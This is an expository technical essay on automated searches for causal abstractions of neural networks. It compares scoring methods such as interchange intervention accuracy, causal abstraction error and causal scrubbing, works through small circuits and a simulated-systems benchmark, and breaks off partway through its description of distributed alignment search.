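# Automated search for causal abstractions of neural networks: objectives and safeguards against gerrymandered mappings

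## Causal abstraction and what a search for one has to produce

A causal abstraction of a neural network is a small causal model, such as a short algorithm, whose behaviour under intervention matches the network's, given a fixed translation from the network's internal states to the small model's variables. The idea is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms trained networks run. Anyone with the weights can compute every activation on any input, change any activation and observe the effect. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) argues that these low-level facts don't give a person an understanding of the principles behind the network's behaviour, while a readable algorithm may be a plausible story with no connection to the network's internals. Causal abstraction provides a way to test experimentally whether that connection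 exists.

A researcher can write down an algorithm and run this test by hand. An automated search maximises a score instead, and optimisation tends to exploit any looseness in the definition of a match. The details of the definition therefore matter more for a search than for a researcher who starts from one sensible hypothesis.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. Running the model starts with the variables that depend on no others and works forward until every variable has a value. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a small circuit as its running example. The circuit has four binary inputs, $A_1$ to $A_4$, and three XNOR gates, each of which outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 when they differ. $B_1$ compares $A_1$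 with $A_2$, $B_2$ compares $A_3$ with $A_4$, and the output $C$ compares $B_1$ with $B_2$. So $C$ is 1, or "yes", when both pairs match or both mismatch. Psychologists have long used a version of this task, with shapes or pictures, to test abstract thought. Humans and chimpanzees pass it, but other primates and pigeons have not been shown to.

A neural network is a causal model too. Its variables are the activations, and its rules are the weighted sums and non-linear functions that produce each layer from the one before.

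An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its usual rule, and lets the rest of the computation run. If someone fixes $B_2$ at 1, the inputs $A_3$ and $A_4$ no longer affect $C$, which equals $B_1$. An interchange intervention takes the chosen value from another run of the same model. The experimenter runs the model on a source input, records the value of one variable, then runs the model on a base input with that variable held at the recorded value. Interpretability researchers often call this activation patching. It is useful for networks because some real input produces each inserted value, so the experimenter does not have to guess which activations are sensible.

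### The consistency condition

Call the network $L$ (low-level) and the proposed algorithm $H$ (high-level). Comparing them takes two translations: a function $\tau$ from states of $L$ to states of $H$, and a function $\omega$ from interventions on $L$ to interventions on $H$. The condition is

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every low-level intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers, where $L_i$ is the network with the intervention in place and $\mathrm{Run}$ gives the values of all variables once the computation has finished. The left side intervenes on the network, lets it run, and translates the result. The right side translates the intervention first and then runs the algorithm. Both routes have to end in the same high-level state, interior variables included. Equal input-output behaviour therefore does not suffice. It guarantees that the outputs agree after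 an intervention on the inputs, but not that the translated interior states agree, nor that the two models still give the same output after an intervention on the interior. Interior interventions can thus separate algorithms that compute the same function in different ways.

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) introduced the condition as "exact transformation" and illustrated its failure with a medical case. Researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but their experiments contradicted one another. Total cholesterol is the sum of two types, LDL and HDL, which affect heart disease in opposite directions. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount, one through LDL and the other through HDL, and have opposite effects on heart disease. No rule that computes heart disease from total cholesterol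 can be right about both diets, so total cholesterol is not a usable high-level variable, even though it looks like a natural one.

Constructive abstraction is the version of the condition that people usually mean for networks. Each high-level variable gets its own non-overlapping group of low-level variables, and a readout function maps the state of each group to a value of its high-level variable. Low-level variables outside every group are unmapped. The groups and readouts determine both $\tau$ and $\omega$, and $H$ is a constructive abstraction of $L$ if the equation holds. Geiger and colleagues prove that any such grouping can be broken down into dropping some variables, merging others into bundles, and merging values that the high-level model does not distinguish.

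### A network that implements the circuit

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a network with hand-set weights for which the three-gate circuit is a constructive abstraction. It takes four inputs $x_1$ to $x_4$, and its non-linearity is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The first hidden layer has four units:

$$h_1=\max(0,x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\max(0,x_2-x_1),\quad h_3=\max(0,x_3-x_4),\quad h_4=\max(0,x_4-x_3)$$

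Write $a=h_1+h_2$ and $b=h_3+h_4$. On an ordinary run $a$ is the size of the difference within the first pair and $b$ the size of the difference within the second. The second hidden layer holds $\max(0,a-b)$, $\max(0,b-a)$, $a$ and $b$. The output unit adds the first two of these and subtracts 0.99 times each of the other two:

$$y=\max\bigl(0,\;|a-b|-0.99\,(a+b)\bigr)$$

An output of 0 means "yes" and a positive output means "no". For the grouping, each $A_i$ reads $x_i$, the variable $B_1$ reads the group $\{h_1,h_2\}$ and takes the value 1 if the two units are equal, $B_2$ does the same with $\{h_3,h_4\}$, and $C$ reads $y$. The second hidden layer is unmapped. (It is not idle, since the whole signal passes through it, but the circuit has no variable that tracks it.)

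For example, the base input could be (1,1,0,1), whose first pair matches and second pair differs, and the source input could be (1,0,1,1), whose first pair differs. The interchange intervention copies $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the source run into the base run, and the corresponding intervention on the circuit copies $B_1$.

| Run | Circuit | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | $y$ | Answer of both |
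| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base (1,1,0,1) | $B_1=1$, $B_2=0$, $C=0$ | (0,0,0,1) | (0,1,0,1) | 0.01 | no |
| Source (1,0,1,1) | $B_1=0$, $B_2=1$, $C=0$ | (1,0,0,0) | (1,0,1,0) | 0.01 | no |
| Base, patched from source | $B_1=0$, $B_2=0$, $C=1$ | (1,0,0,1) | (0,0,1,1) | 0 | yes |

In the patched run, the sum at the output unit is −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0. Both models change from "no" to "yes", although base and source each give "no" on their own. The patch therefore carried over the fact that the first pair differs rather than the source's answer, and the rest of the network combined that fact with the second pair as the circuit predicts.

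The 0.99 needs its minus sign. With +0.99, the output would be 1.99 on the base run and 1.98 after the patch. Both mean "no", so the network would not implement the circuit. Geiger and colleagues work through a larger version of the same network, and their output formula has a minus sign in front of both terms.

The match is exact for binary inputs. Whichever run the hidden units' values come from, $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, so there are only four cases to check. If both are 0, $y$ is 0. If both are 1, the sum is −1.98 and $y$ is 0. If exactly one is 1, $y$ is 0.01. In the larger version, the inputs are three shapes, each encoded by two neurons with arbitrary activation values. Geiger and colleagues supply code that checks the match over all 81 inputs, 81² interchange interventions with one source and 81³ with two.

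The readout for $B_1$ fails if $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both set to 1 during the base run. No input produces this state, because $x_1-x_2$ and $x_2-x_1$ cannot both be positive. The two units are equal, so the readout gives $B_1=1$ and the circuit's answer is "no". But in the network $a$ is now 2 and $b$ is 1, so the sum at the output is 1 − 2.97 and the answer is "yes". The circuit is a constructive abstraction of this network only if the readout has no value for the state (1,1). The definition in Geiger and colleagues permits such gaps, and they note that the earlier definition by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern did not. The gap limits what a match establishes, because the circuit describes the network only in the states that inputs produce.

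### Recoding before grouping

Networks that learn their weights by gradient descent rarely keep one quantity in one set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues show the problem with a model that computes the logical AND of two binary inputs through two neurons which hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

$$y_1=0.94\,x_1+0.34\,x_2,\qquad y_2=-0.34\,x_1+0.94\,x_2$$

The output unit undoes the rotation, adds the two results, and gives 1 if the sum is 2. The hidden layer fully encodes both inputs, but neither neuron holds either input by itself. Patching $y_1$ alone from source (1,0) into base (0,1) changes the hidden state to (0.94, 0.94). Undoing the rotation then gives roughly (0.56, 1.20), which corresponds to no input, and the output stays at 0. Rotating the hidden state back, replacing the coordinate that holds $x_1$ with the source's value, and rotating forward again instead produces the code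 for (1,1). The output is then 1, which is what AND gives when the first input switches on.

The rotation is an example of an alignment map, an invertible recoding of activations applied before the grouping. Because the map is invertible, the recoded network performs the same computation in different coordinates. Geiger, Harding and Icard call $H$ an abstraction under translation of $L$ if $H$ is a constructive abstraction of some recoding of $L$ from an allowed class. The class could contain only rotations, all invertible linear maps, or every invertible function. They report that earlier work could not find a suitable grouping of raw neurons in networks trained on the pairs task, but that rotating one hidden layer was enough to recover the three-gate circuit.

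But recoding can also create structure that the original computation does not use. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit with two interior variables. $D_1$ records whether the first pair matches, and $D_2$ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output copies $D_2$, and $D_1$ affects nothing downstream. Recoding $(D_1,D_2)$ as $(D_1,\mathrm{XNOR}(D_1,D_2))$ is invertible, and the new second coordinate equals $B_2$ on every input. This gives exactly the three-gate circuit, where $B_1$ does affect the output. The effect appears because setting $B_1$ to 1 in the recoded model requires fixing $D_1$ at 1 in the original and also replacing the rule for $D_2$ with a comparison of $A_3$ and $A_4$ alone.

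Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept even this as implementation in a minimal sense, because the recoding gives full control over the system for every question that can be posed in terms of the three-gate circuit. But they say it need not be a good explanation. A good explanation should also predict what the system does on untried inputs, and variables that don't reflect how the system works are unlikely to help with that. This seems right. It means that any claim of abstraction depends heavily on which recodings are permitted, because with no restriction almost any algorithm fits almost any network.

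### Where the definitions came from

The idea of grouping many fine-grained variables into a few coarse ones goes back at least to Herbert Simon and Albert Ando in 1961. Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona applied it to causal models in 2015 and 2016, clustering micro-variables into macro-variables while preserving cause and effect. Rubenstein and colleagues stated the general consistency condition in 2017, for models with random inputs. Their version let the modeller choose the two translations, the set of permitted interventions, and the probability distribution over inputs.

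Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, tightened the definition because those choices can hide differences that matter. Under the earlier definition, any two unrelated models are exact transformations of each other if no interventions are permitted, each model has all its probability on a single input, and $\tau$ sends every state of one model to the one state that the other reaches. Beckers and Halpern rule this out by requiring a match for every distribution over inputs. A free choice of $\omega$ causes a separate problem. In one of their examples, $X_2$ copies $X_1$ in one model, while the two variables are independent in another. If the only permitted interventions set $X_1$ in the first model and set both variables to the same value in the second, a suitable $\omega$ pairs these interventions, and the models count as abstractions of each other even though $X_1$ causes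 $X_2$ only in the first. Beckers and Halpern therefore let $\tau$ determine $\omega$. They also require every high-level state to have some low-level state that $\tau$ maps to it, which stops a modeller from adding high-level variables with no low-level counterpart.

*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives another example of the problem that searches face. It shows that a $\tau$ that only shuffles values of equal probability can count as an exact transformation, even when the shuffle has no causal meaning. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) argues that its own probabilistic framework avoids this problem because its consistency condition holds independently of the probabilities, so no choice of distribution can hide a difference.

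The strictest definition in Beckers and Halpern is constructive abstraction. The next strictest, strong abstraction, requires every possible intervention on the high-level model to have a low-level counterpart but does not require separate groups. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that the groups follow from strong abstraction under some minor technical conditions, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) still calls this a conjecture. Geiger and various co-authors applied constructive abstraction to neural networks, where the computation is deterministic and the loophole about probabilities does not arise. They also added the recoding step, which was necessary because of how trained networks store information. This step restores some of the freedom that Beckers and Halpern had removed. Although $\tau$ still determines $\omega$, a simple setting of a high-level variable can again correspond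 to a complicated operation on the network.

### The two halves of a candidate

A search returns a candidate, which consists of a high-level model and an abstraction map. The map comprises the alignment map, the assignment of recoded coordinates to high-level variables, and the readouts. On the network's side, the search only has to find the recoding and the choice of coordinates, because the interior readouts can be constructed from the rest of the candidate. Geiger and colleagues do this by running the network and the high-level model on the same input and giving the state of each group of coordinates the value that its variable has in the high-level run. States that no input produces get no value. If two inputs put a group into the same state but the high-level model gives its variable different values, no readout exists and the candidate fails.

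A search can fix the high-level model, fix the map, or vary both. Gradient methods for locating a variable fix the high-level model. The researcher writes down the three-gate circuit, and the program looks for a rotation and a set of coordinates that behave like $B_1$. If it finds none, that is evidence against this circuit, but only at the layer and within the class of recodings that the program covered, and it doesn't show which circuit would be better. A search for formulas or programs can instead fix the map, treat the variables and their values as data, and look for rules that connect them. A search that varies both faces a nested problem, because each new high-level model needs its own map before it can be scored.

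A search that can choose the high-level model can also obtain a match by writing the network's exceptions into that model. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that follows the three-gate circuit except that it treats one particular pair of different inputs as the same. The circuit then fails the consistency condition, but a circuit with that exception written into the rule for $B_2$ passes. A search over high-level models that maximises agreement will therefore select the circuit with the exception. Geiger, Harding and Icard still see reasons to keep the plain circuit. It is simpler, it may predict more, and it is needed to identify the network's treatment of that pair as an error.

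## Choosing the score that the search maximises

A search needs a score that ranks its candidates. The exact consistency condition is pass or fail, so it rejects a circuit that fails on one intervention in a million as well as one that fails on half of them, and it gives no measure of whether the search is getting closer. Researchers therefore use graded scores, which differ in what they compare and which interventions they sample. Maximising a score favours mappings that do well on what it checks, even if they fail on what it doesn't.

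### Scores that need no interior interventions

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case where most of the obvious scores fail. A system takes a number $x$, computes $m=2x+1$, and then computes $y=1.5m+0.5$. A rival explanation keeps the rule for $m$ but makes $y$ depend directly on $x$, as $y=3x+2$. The two agree on both $m$ and $y$ for every $x$.

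Both explanations get full marks on scores for matching outputs and for how strongly the output responds to changes in the input. Decodable information doesn't separate them either. It is usually measured with a probe, a small model trained to read a quantity off the network's activations. The probe can read $m$ whether or not anything downstream uses it, which is why Geiger and colleagues warn that a successful probe does not guarantee a causal role. A complexity penalty doesn't separate the explanations because each has two linear rules with two constants each. Information-bottleneck scores reward a variable for discarding detail about the input while keeping what predicts the output. They rate $m$ equally in both explanations, since it predicts $y$ perfectly in each.

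One interior intervention rules out the rival. Setting $m$ to 7 while $x$ is 1 gives $y=11$ in the system, but the rival predicts 5.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\Pr_{i\sim P}\bigl[\mathrm{Out}(\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)))=\mathrm{Out}(\mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}))\bigr]$$

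Here $P$ is the distribution from which the experimenter draws base inputs, source inputs and the variables to exchange. If base and source are always the same input, IIA reduces to ordinary agreement on outputs. Geiger and colleagues treat IIA as one case of a general recipe for graded scores, in which one chooses a measure of similarity between two high-level states, a distribution over interventions, and a statistic that turns the results into one number. IIA measures similarity by exact equality of outputs and averages the results.

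The hand-set network from the previous section shows how the score behaves. Its correct candidate reads $B_1$ from the two units $h_1$ and $h_2$, and gets an IIA of 100%. Suppose a search proposes $h_1$ alone. Outputs on ordinary runs still agree perfectly, because the proposal changes neither the network nor the circuit. To compute the IIA for exchanging $B_1$, take base and source uniformly from the 16 inputs and look at the first pair in the source:

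- It is (1,0) in a quarter of cases. Then $h_1$ carries over a 1, and the two models always agree.
- It is (0,1) in another quarter. Then $h_1$ carries over a 0, and they agree only if the first pair in the base is also (0,1), which happens a quarter of the time.
- Its two members are equal in the remaining half. Then they agree unless the first pair in the base is (0,1), so three quarters of the time.

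The total is 11/16, or 69%. A unit with no effect on anything would get 50%, so an IIA of 69% is a weaker result than it sounds. The score also does not show that the candidate fails the exact definition. The state $h_1=0$ occurs both when the first pair matches and when it is (0,1), so no readout for $B_1$ exists. IIA can still be computed because it copies activations from run to run without decoding the values they encode.

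A second drawback of that convenience is that IIA compares only outputs. Someone could add a variable to the three-gate circuit that compares $A_1$ with $A_3$ but affects nothing, and assign it to an idle unit in the network. Exchanging that unit changes no output in either model, so the IIA stays at 100% whatever rule the variable has. Even a perfect IIA therefore does not establish a causal abstraction. Comparing only outputs is still common. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a method for estimating how well a candidate holds up under sampled interventions, also compares outputs or scores, on the grounds that most interpretability experiments provide nothing else.

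### Causal abstraction error

Méloux and colleagues propose causal abstraction error (CAE), the average mismatch between the two models under sampled interventions. Lower is better, so a search minimises it. In its top-down form,

$$\mathrm{CAE}_{\downarrow}=\mathbb{E}_{\nu,\mu,u}\Bigl[D\bigl(H_{\nu}(Y\mid u),\;\tau_Y(L_{\mu}(Y\mid u))\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $\nu$ is an intervention on the high-level model, $\mu$ is a matching intervention on the network, $u$ is the input or other background condition of the run, translated for the high-level model where necessary, and $D$ is a measure of distance. $Y$ is whichever set of high-level variables the experimenter decides to compare, and it may include interior ones. Each sample takes six steps:

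1. Choose how many high-level variables to set, with every number from 1 up to a cap equally likely.
2. Choose which variables to set, with every subset of that size equally likely.
3. Choose a value for each, uniformly from its range and independently of the others.
4. For each chosen variable, draw one of the network states that its readout maps to the chosen value.
5. With a probability that the experimenter fixes in advance, also overwrite the unmapped variables. Continuous ones get Gaussian noise, integers get a shift of −1, 0 or 1, and Booleans get a random new value.
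6. Run both models, translate the network's result, and record the distance.

Step 5 is the faithfulness test. It makes no matching intervention on the high-level model, because leaving a variable out of the mapping implies that it is irrelevant. If disturbing that variable changes the translated result, the error rises. Without this step, a search could leave out parts of the network that don't fit the high-level model without increasing the error. In the example above, the proposal that reads $B_1$ from $h_1$ alone leaves $h_2$ unmapped. On the input (1,1,1,1), setting $h_2$ to 1 changes the network's answer from "yes" to "no", while the circuit still gives "yes".

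The bottom-up form draws network states first, then uses the readouts to find the corresponding high-level intervention. Méloux and colleagues say that the two forms give zero for the same candidates. Nonzero values can differ because the two forms weight states differently. In one of their systems, a high-level variable is 1 only when a gene's activity is at the highest of three levels. Top-down sampling sets this variable to 1 half the time, whereas drawing the three levels uniformly would set it to 1 a third of the time. When Méloux and colleagues reversed the causal rule in this system's explanation, top-down sampling gave the higher error because it intervened directly on the states that exposed the mistake.

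CAE needs an explicit readout for every variable, and step 4 inverts each readout to find the states that match a given value. Someone without readouts for a trained network can build them from its runs, as the previous section described. The matching states are then exactly the activations recorded on inputs for which the high-level variable takes that value. Step 4 becomes an ordinary interchange intervention with the source chosen by value. CAE then differs from IIA mainly in that it compares interior variables and disturbs what the candidate leaves out.

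### Averages and worst cases

IIA and CAE both average over interventions. Other researchers, including Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) and Zennaro and colleagues (2023), take the largest error over all interventions instead. If there are finitely many interventions and each has some chance of being selected, the average error is zero exactly when the largest error is zero. The choice between average and largest error therefore matters only for imperfect candidates, which are nearly all the candidates that a search evaluates.

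Suppose the network follows the three-gate circuit except for one misjudged pair of inputs. Three shapes give nine ordered pairs, so if the exception affects only the second pair, the plain circuit is wrong on one input in nine, an average error of about 11%. With a thousand shapes, the average error would be one in a million. Measured by exact agreement, the worst-case error is 1 in both cases. It would also be 1 for a circuit that was wrong about everything, so a search can't use it to distinguish a nearly correct circuit from a useless one. Sampling interventions can also underestimate the worst-case error, because the largest sampled error may be below the true maximum but can't exceed it.

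The average has the opposite weakness, since a systematic error barely affects the score if it is rare under the chosen distribution. A later section covers how many interventions it takes to find such errors. The average still seems clearly preferable for the search itself, and a worst-case check makes more sense on the few candidates that remain afterwards.

The average error can also be bounded when a search proceeds in stages, first summarising a network by a medium-sized model and then summarising that model. Méloux and colleagues prove that the error of the combined abstraction is at most the sum of the two stages' errors if $D$ is total variation distance and the distributions of interventions fit together across levels. The proof uses the triangle inequality and the fact that applying the same fixed map to two distributions cannot increase the distance between them. The bound does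 not hold in general for KL divergence, which violates the triangle inequality.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., 2022) tests explanations without intervening on the high-level model. It starts from the idea that an explanation implies which activations one can replace without changing the network's behaviour. If the three-gate circuit is right, any two inputs whose first pairs both match are interchangeable for $B_1$.

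The algorithm works backwards from the output and replaces the signal on every connection in the network. If the explanation treats a connection as irrelevant, the new signal comes from a random input. Otherwise, it comes from an input chosen at random from those that give the relevant high-level variable the same value as the base input does. The algorithm then repeats this for the parts of the network that produced the new signal, until it reaches the inputs. The score is the proportion of the network's original performance that remains.

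With the base input (1,1,0,1), scrubbing might take the first pair's signal from (0,0,1,1), since $B_1$ is 1 for both, and check that the answer is still "no". It would never take the signal from (1,0,1,1), whose first two bits differ. That patch turned two "no" answers into a "yes" in the previous section, and it is a more informative test because the circuit predicts a change. Scrubbing only tests predictions that nothing will change, so a vague explanation can easily pass. If every high-level variable stores the whole input, the only eligible replacement for an activation is the same activation, and performance is fully preserved.

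In another respect, scrubbing is stricter than IIA. It also replaces the supposedly irrelevant signals, so it tests faithfulness as well. It handles each connection separately, so one unit can send different values to different downstream components, which is not possible with an ordinary interchange intervention. A search could use scrubbing as a filter, but not as its only objective, because it doesn't give more specific explanations a higher score.

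### A benchmark with known answers

Arguments of this kind show that a score can fail, but not how often it does. Méloux and colleagues tested over thirty scores on ten simulated systems for which the right high-level explanation is already known:

- a gas of 128 simulated particles, explained by the gas laws
- a simulated population of predators and prey, explained by the Lotka-Volterra equations
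- diffusing particles, explained by the heat equation in one dimension
- a vibrating lattice, explained by the heat equation in two dimensions
- a magnetic material, explained by the Ising model
- a gene network in fruit fly embryos, explained by a rule with two variables
- a 2-bit adder described wire by wire, explained by arithmetic on whole numbers
- a half-adder described by its voltages, explained by Boolean gates
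- the MOS 6502 processor, described at the level of transistors, gates and instructions
- a small transformer, explained by a program that ranks the items in a list

For each system, they wrote the abstraction map by hand and then made a change that broke the explanation. They replaced XOR with OR in the adder, reversed the comparison in the ranking program, linked the gene rule to the wrong cells, fixed one bit of the processor's accumulator at 0, and compressed the gas until the ideal gas law no longer held. A good score should be near zero for the intact explanation and clearly higher for the broken one. On a scale from 0 to 1, they set the limits at 0.10 for the intact explanation and 0.15 for the broken one. They chose these limits after looking at the results, which is a reason for some caution about the exact success rates.

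Many scores, such as those that compare trajectories over time, were ruled out because they apply only to some systems. Information-bottleneck scores applied widely but gave high errors to correct explanations. So did Sobol indices, which divide the variation in the output among the inputs, although Méloux and colleagues admit they ran these on too few samples. The causal abstraction scores applied to every system and best separated intact explanations from broken ones.

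A search needs a graded score, and the gas example suggests that CAE can provide one. The ideal gas law makes pressure proportional to temperature. When Méloux and colleagues changed this to temperature raised to a power, the error was near zero at the correct power of 1 and rose steadily on both sides, to about 0.7 at a power of 0.5 and 0.42 at 1.5. A search could follow that slope to the correct power. Small differences in error are a less reliable guide. Méloux and colleagues also compared the ideal gas law with the Van der Waals equation, which corrects for particle size and attraction. In their figures for a dilute gas, the Van der Waals equation has the lower error in only one of three set-ups (0.014 against 0.023) and the higher error in the other two, although they describe it as slightly more faithful under most conditions. Each figure rests on ten samples, so these gaps are probably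 noise, and a search that ranked candidates by them would be choosing more or less at random.

### Six controlled failures

Méloux and colleagues also built six small test cases, each with a valid and an invalid version that ordinary observation cannot tell apart. They computed every score 100 times on both versions and tested whether the difference was statistically significant. No score based on outputs, input sensitivity or information consistently distinguished the valid version from the invalid one across the six cases.

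| Experiment | What is wrong | IIA | CAE without faithfulness test | Full CAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Hidden confounder | An omitted variable scales the output | missed | missed | caught |
| 2. XOR leak | Two omitted variables can switch the output on | missed | missed | caught |
| 3. Wrong intermediate | An interior rule is wrong and a later rule compensates | missed | caught | caught |
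| 4. Spurious mediator | The model has $m$ causing $y$, but it does not | caught | caught | caught |
| 5. Unreachable states | The rule is wrong for a value that no input produces | caught | caught | caught |
| 6. Wrong direction | The model leaves out the effect of $m$ on $y$ | missed | caught | caught |

In the first experiment, the explanation predicts the final number of prey from the initial numbers of prey and predators. The actual system multiplies the final number by $1+\gamma r$, where $r$ is a food resource that the explanation leaves out. The resource stays at zero unless someone disturbs it, so only the faithfulness test reveals its influence. CAE was near 0 without the test and near 1 with it.

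The XOR leak shows the same problem more clearly. In the explanation, $X$ determines $M$, $M$ determines $Y$, and two further variables, $a$ and $b$, are irrelevant. In the invalid system, $y$ is 1 if $m$ is 1 or if exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1.

| $a,b$ | $y$ when $m=0$ | $y$ when $m=1$ | Prediction for $m=0$ / $m=1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0,0 | 0 | 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 0,1 | **1** | 1 | 0 / 1 |
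| 1,0 | **1** | 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 1,1 | 0 | 1 | 0 / 1 |

While $a$ and $b$ are both 0, the prediction is always right, however often someone sets $m$. If the test gives $a$ and $b$ independent random values and $m$ is 0 half the time, the prediction fails in two of the eight equally likely cases. The average error is then 0.25 if every sample includes the disturbance, and 0.125 if half of them do. The second figure would fall below the main benchmark's limit of 0.15, though it is easy to distinguish from the valid system's error of zero.

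The way of disturbing the variables matters just as much. Zero ablation, a common method that sets all the omitted activations to zero, would miss this leak, as would any method that gives $a$ and $b$ the same value. Causal scrubbing would also miss it if $a$ and $b$ are 0 on every input, because it only inserts values from real runs. Whether a leak that no input triggers is worth catching depends on the explanation's purpose. The explanation predicts the system's behaviour on those inputs perfectly, but it would mislead anyone who edits the system's internals or runs the system on new inputs that do affect $a$ and $b$.

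In the third experiment, the system computes $m=2x$ and $z=m+3$, while the explanation computes $m=3x$ and $z=\tfrac{2}{3}m+3$. IIA cannot distinguish them, because a value of $m$ copied from a source run leads to the same $z$ in both. CAE can, because it sets $m$ to the same number in both. With $m=6$, for example, the system gives 9 and the explanation gives 7. This difference counts as an error only because the readout is fixed in advance. A search that learns its own readout can define the high-level $M$ as 1.5 times the low-level $m$, which makes the explanation a perfect abstraction in different units. CAE's advantage over IIA in this experiment is therefore likely to disappear in such a search.

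The fourth and sixth experiments use the two explanations from the start of this section. In the fourth, the system computes $y$ directly from $x$ and the explanation routes it through $m$. In the sixth, the system routes it through $m$ and the explanation computes it directly from $x$. The fifth has a variable $M$ with possible values 0 to 3, but inputs produce only 0 and 2. The output is on when $M \geq 2$ in the system and when $M \geq 1$ in the explanation, so the two disagree only when $M$ is 1.

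Two of the IIA results don't match what its definition implies. IIA should detect the faulty explanation in the sixth experiment, because with $x=0$ in the base and $x=1$ in the source, copying $m$ over gives $y=5$ in the system, while the explanation still predicts 2. It should miss the one in the fifth, because no source run produces the value 1. Méloux and colleagues report the reverse in both cases and don't explain it. The cause may be how their implementation samples source runs or adds noise. The first two experiments are stronger evidence against IIA. It fails there because it never intervenes on the variables that the explanation leaves out, which is true of any implementation.

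### When the faithfulness test rejects good candidates

Disturbing the omitted variables can also raise the error of a correct explanation, which lowers the test's specificity (its ability to pass correct explanations). In the fifth experiment, the disturbances sometimes pushed the system into a region of values that no input reaches, which caused errors in the valid explanation. This narrowed the gap between the valid and invalid explanations, and full CAE needed more samples than the version without the test, though it still caught the failure.

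The same problem could be worse in a trained network. Gaussian noise in thousands of activations produces states unlike anything the network computes on real inputs, and its behaviour in those states may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Replacing the omitted activations with values from other inputs, as causal scrubbing does, is a milder test that should reject fewer good candidates, but it would let the XOR leak through. Running both tests seems sensible. A candidate that fails the milder test has a real problem, while one that fails only under noise needs a closer look.

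The faithfulness test can also raise a false alarm over variables that the explanation skips but does not treat as irrelevant. In the pairs network, the correct candidate leaves the second hidden layer unmapped. On the input (0,0,0,0), setting the first unit of that layer to 1 changes the answer from "yes" to "no", so the test would reject a perfect abstraction. Méloux and colleagues avoid this by declaring some variables internal, which exempts them from the test. In the adder, for example, they exempt the wires inside the gates. This works when a person who knows the system chooses the exemptions. A search that chose them itself could exempt any variable that raised its error, so the researcher should fix the exemptions beforehand, for instance by exempting only layers between two mapped layers.

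### How far the benchmark carries over to a search

The ten systems are much tidier than a trained network. The high-level models are all deterministic, and many of the hand-written maps do very little. For the gas, the simulator already outputs pressure, volume and temperature, and the map passes them on unchanged. The faithfulness test disturbs unmapped variables, which most of the systems don't have. Méloux and colleagues say only the adder and the gene network have them, but elsewhere they say the adder has none. The evidence for the faithfulness test therefore comes almost entirely from the first two controlled experiments.

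The only neural network is the transformer, which was compiled rather than trained. Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, produced it from the same ranking program that serves as its explanation. In the main benchmark, the transformer ranks lists of three items, and the abstraction covers only the input items and output ranks, so no high-level variable corresponds to a hidden layer. The benchmark therefore doesn't test search on a trained network, where the variables could be anywhere and the map has to be found.

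CAE also takes the map as given. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a gerrymandered map could still pass if someone made it complex enough. They expect separate groups for each variable, the faithfulness test, and setting several variables at once to give some protection, but they don't claim that these are sufficient. Their experiments don't test this, because a person chose every map.

They recommend CAE as an objective for symbolic, gradient-based and evolutionary searches, but they leave such searches to future work, and none seems to have appeared by October 2026. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) does search for abstractions automatically, but it uses an objective from causal discovery. For now, the cautious approach is to search with an averaged score on outputs, which takes little compute and needs no explicit readouts, and then compute CAE with the faithfulness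 test for the best candidates. If many of them fail, that is a reason to move the test into the objective, though this requires more runs for every candidate.

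## Gradient search for the place of a proposed variable

When a person supplies the high-level model, the search only has to find the part of the network that holds each interior variable. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

### Why trying every assignment fails

If a layer has $d$ neurons and the high-level model has two interior variables, each neuron can be assigned to the first variable, the second or neither. This gives $3^d$ possible assignments, each of which needs its own round of interventions. For $d=8$, there are 6,561 assignments, which take under two hours to test at one second each. For $d=768$, the width of a layer in the language model BERT, there are about $10^{366}$.

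In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) took about a second to test one assignment in a small network. At that rate, they estimated, trying every way of picking 16 neurons out of 32 for a single variable would take about 19 years. They tried only blocks of neighbouring neurons instead. But the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so there is little reason to expect a variable to occupy a block.

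Even an exhaustive search would miss variables that are spread over several neurons, as in the AND network from the first section. The paper uses a close relative of that network. Its two hidden neurons are

$$h_1=0.94\,x_1-0.34\,x_2,\qquad h_2=0.34\,x_1+0.94\,x_2$$

and it answers "true" if $h_1+h_2$ exceeds 1.8. There are only nine ways to assign these two neurons, and none of them passes every interchange intervention.

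### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues used gradient descent instead of testing candidate assignments. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), looks for directions in a layer's activation space, each of which can combine any number of neurons. Rotating a direction by a small amount changes the network's output only slightly, so the search can use the gradient to choose which way to rotate it.

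The user chooses a layer, a variable $X$ of the high-level model, and a number $k$ of dimensions for it. Both models stay frozen throughout. The search starts from a random rotation of the layer and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a base input and a source input, and run the network on both.
2. Rotate the layer's activations from both runs.
3. Replace the first $k$ rotated coordinates of the base run with those of the source run.
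4. Rotate back, and let the network finish the base run from the altered activations.
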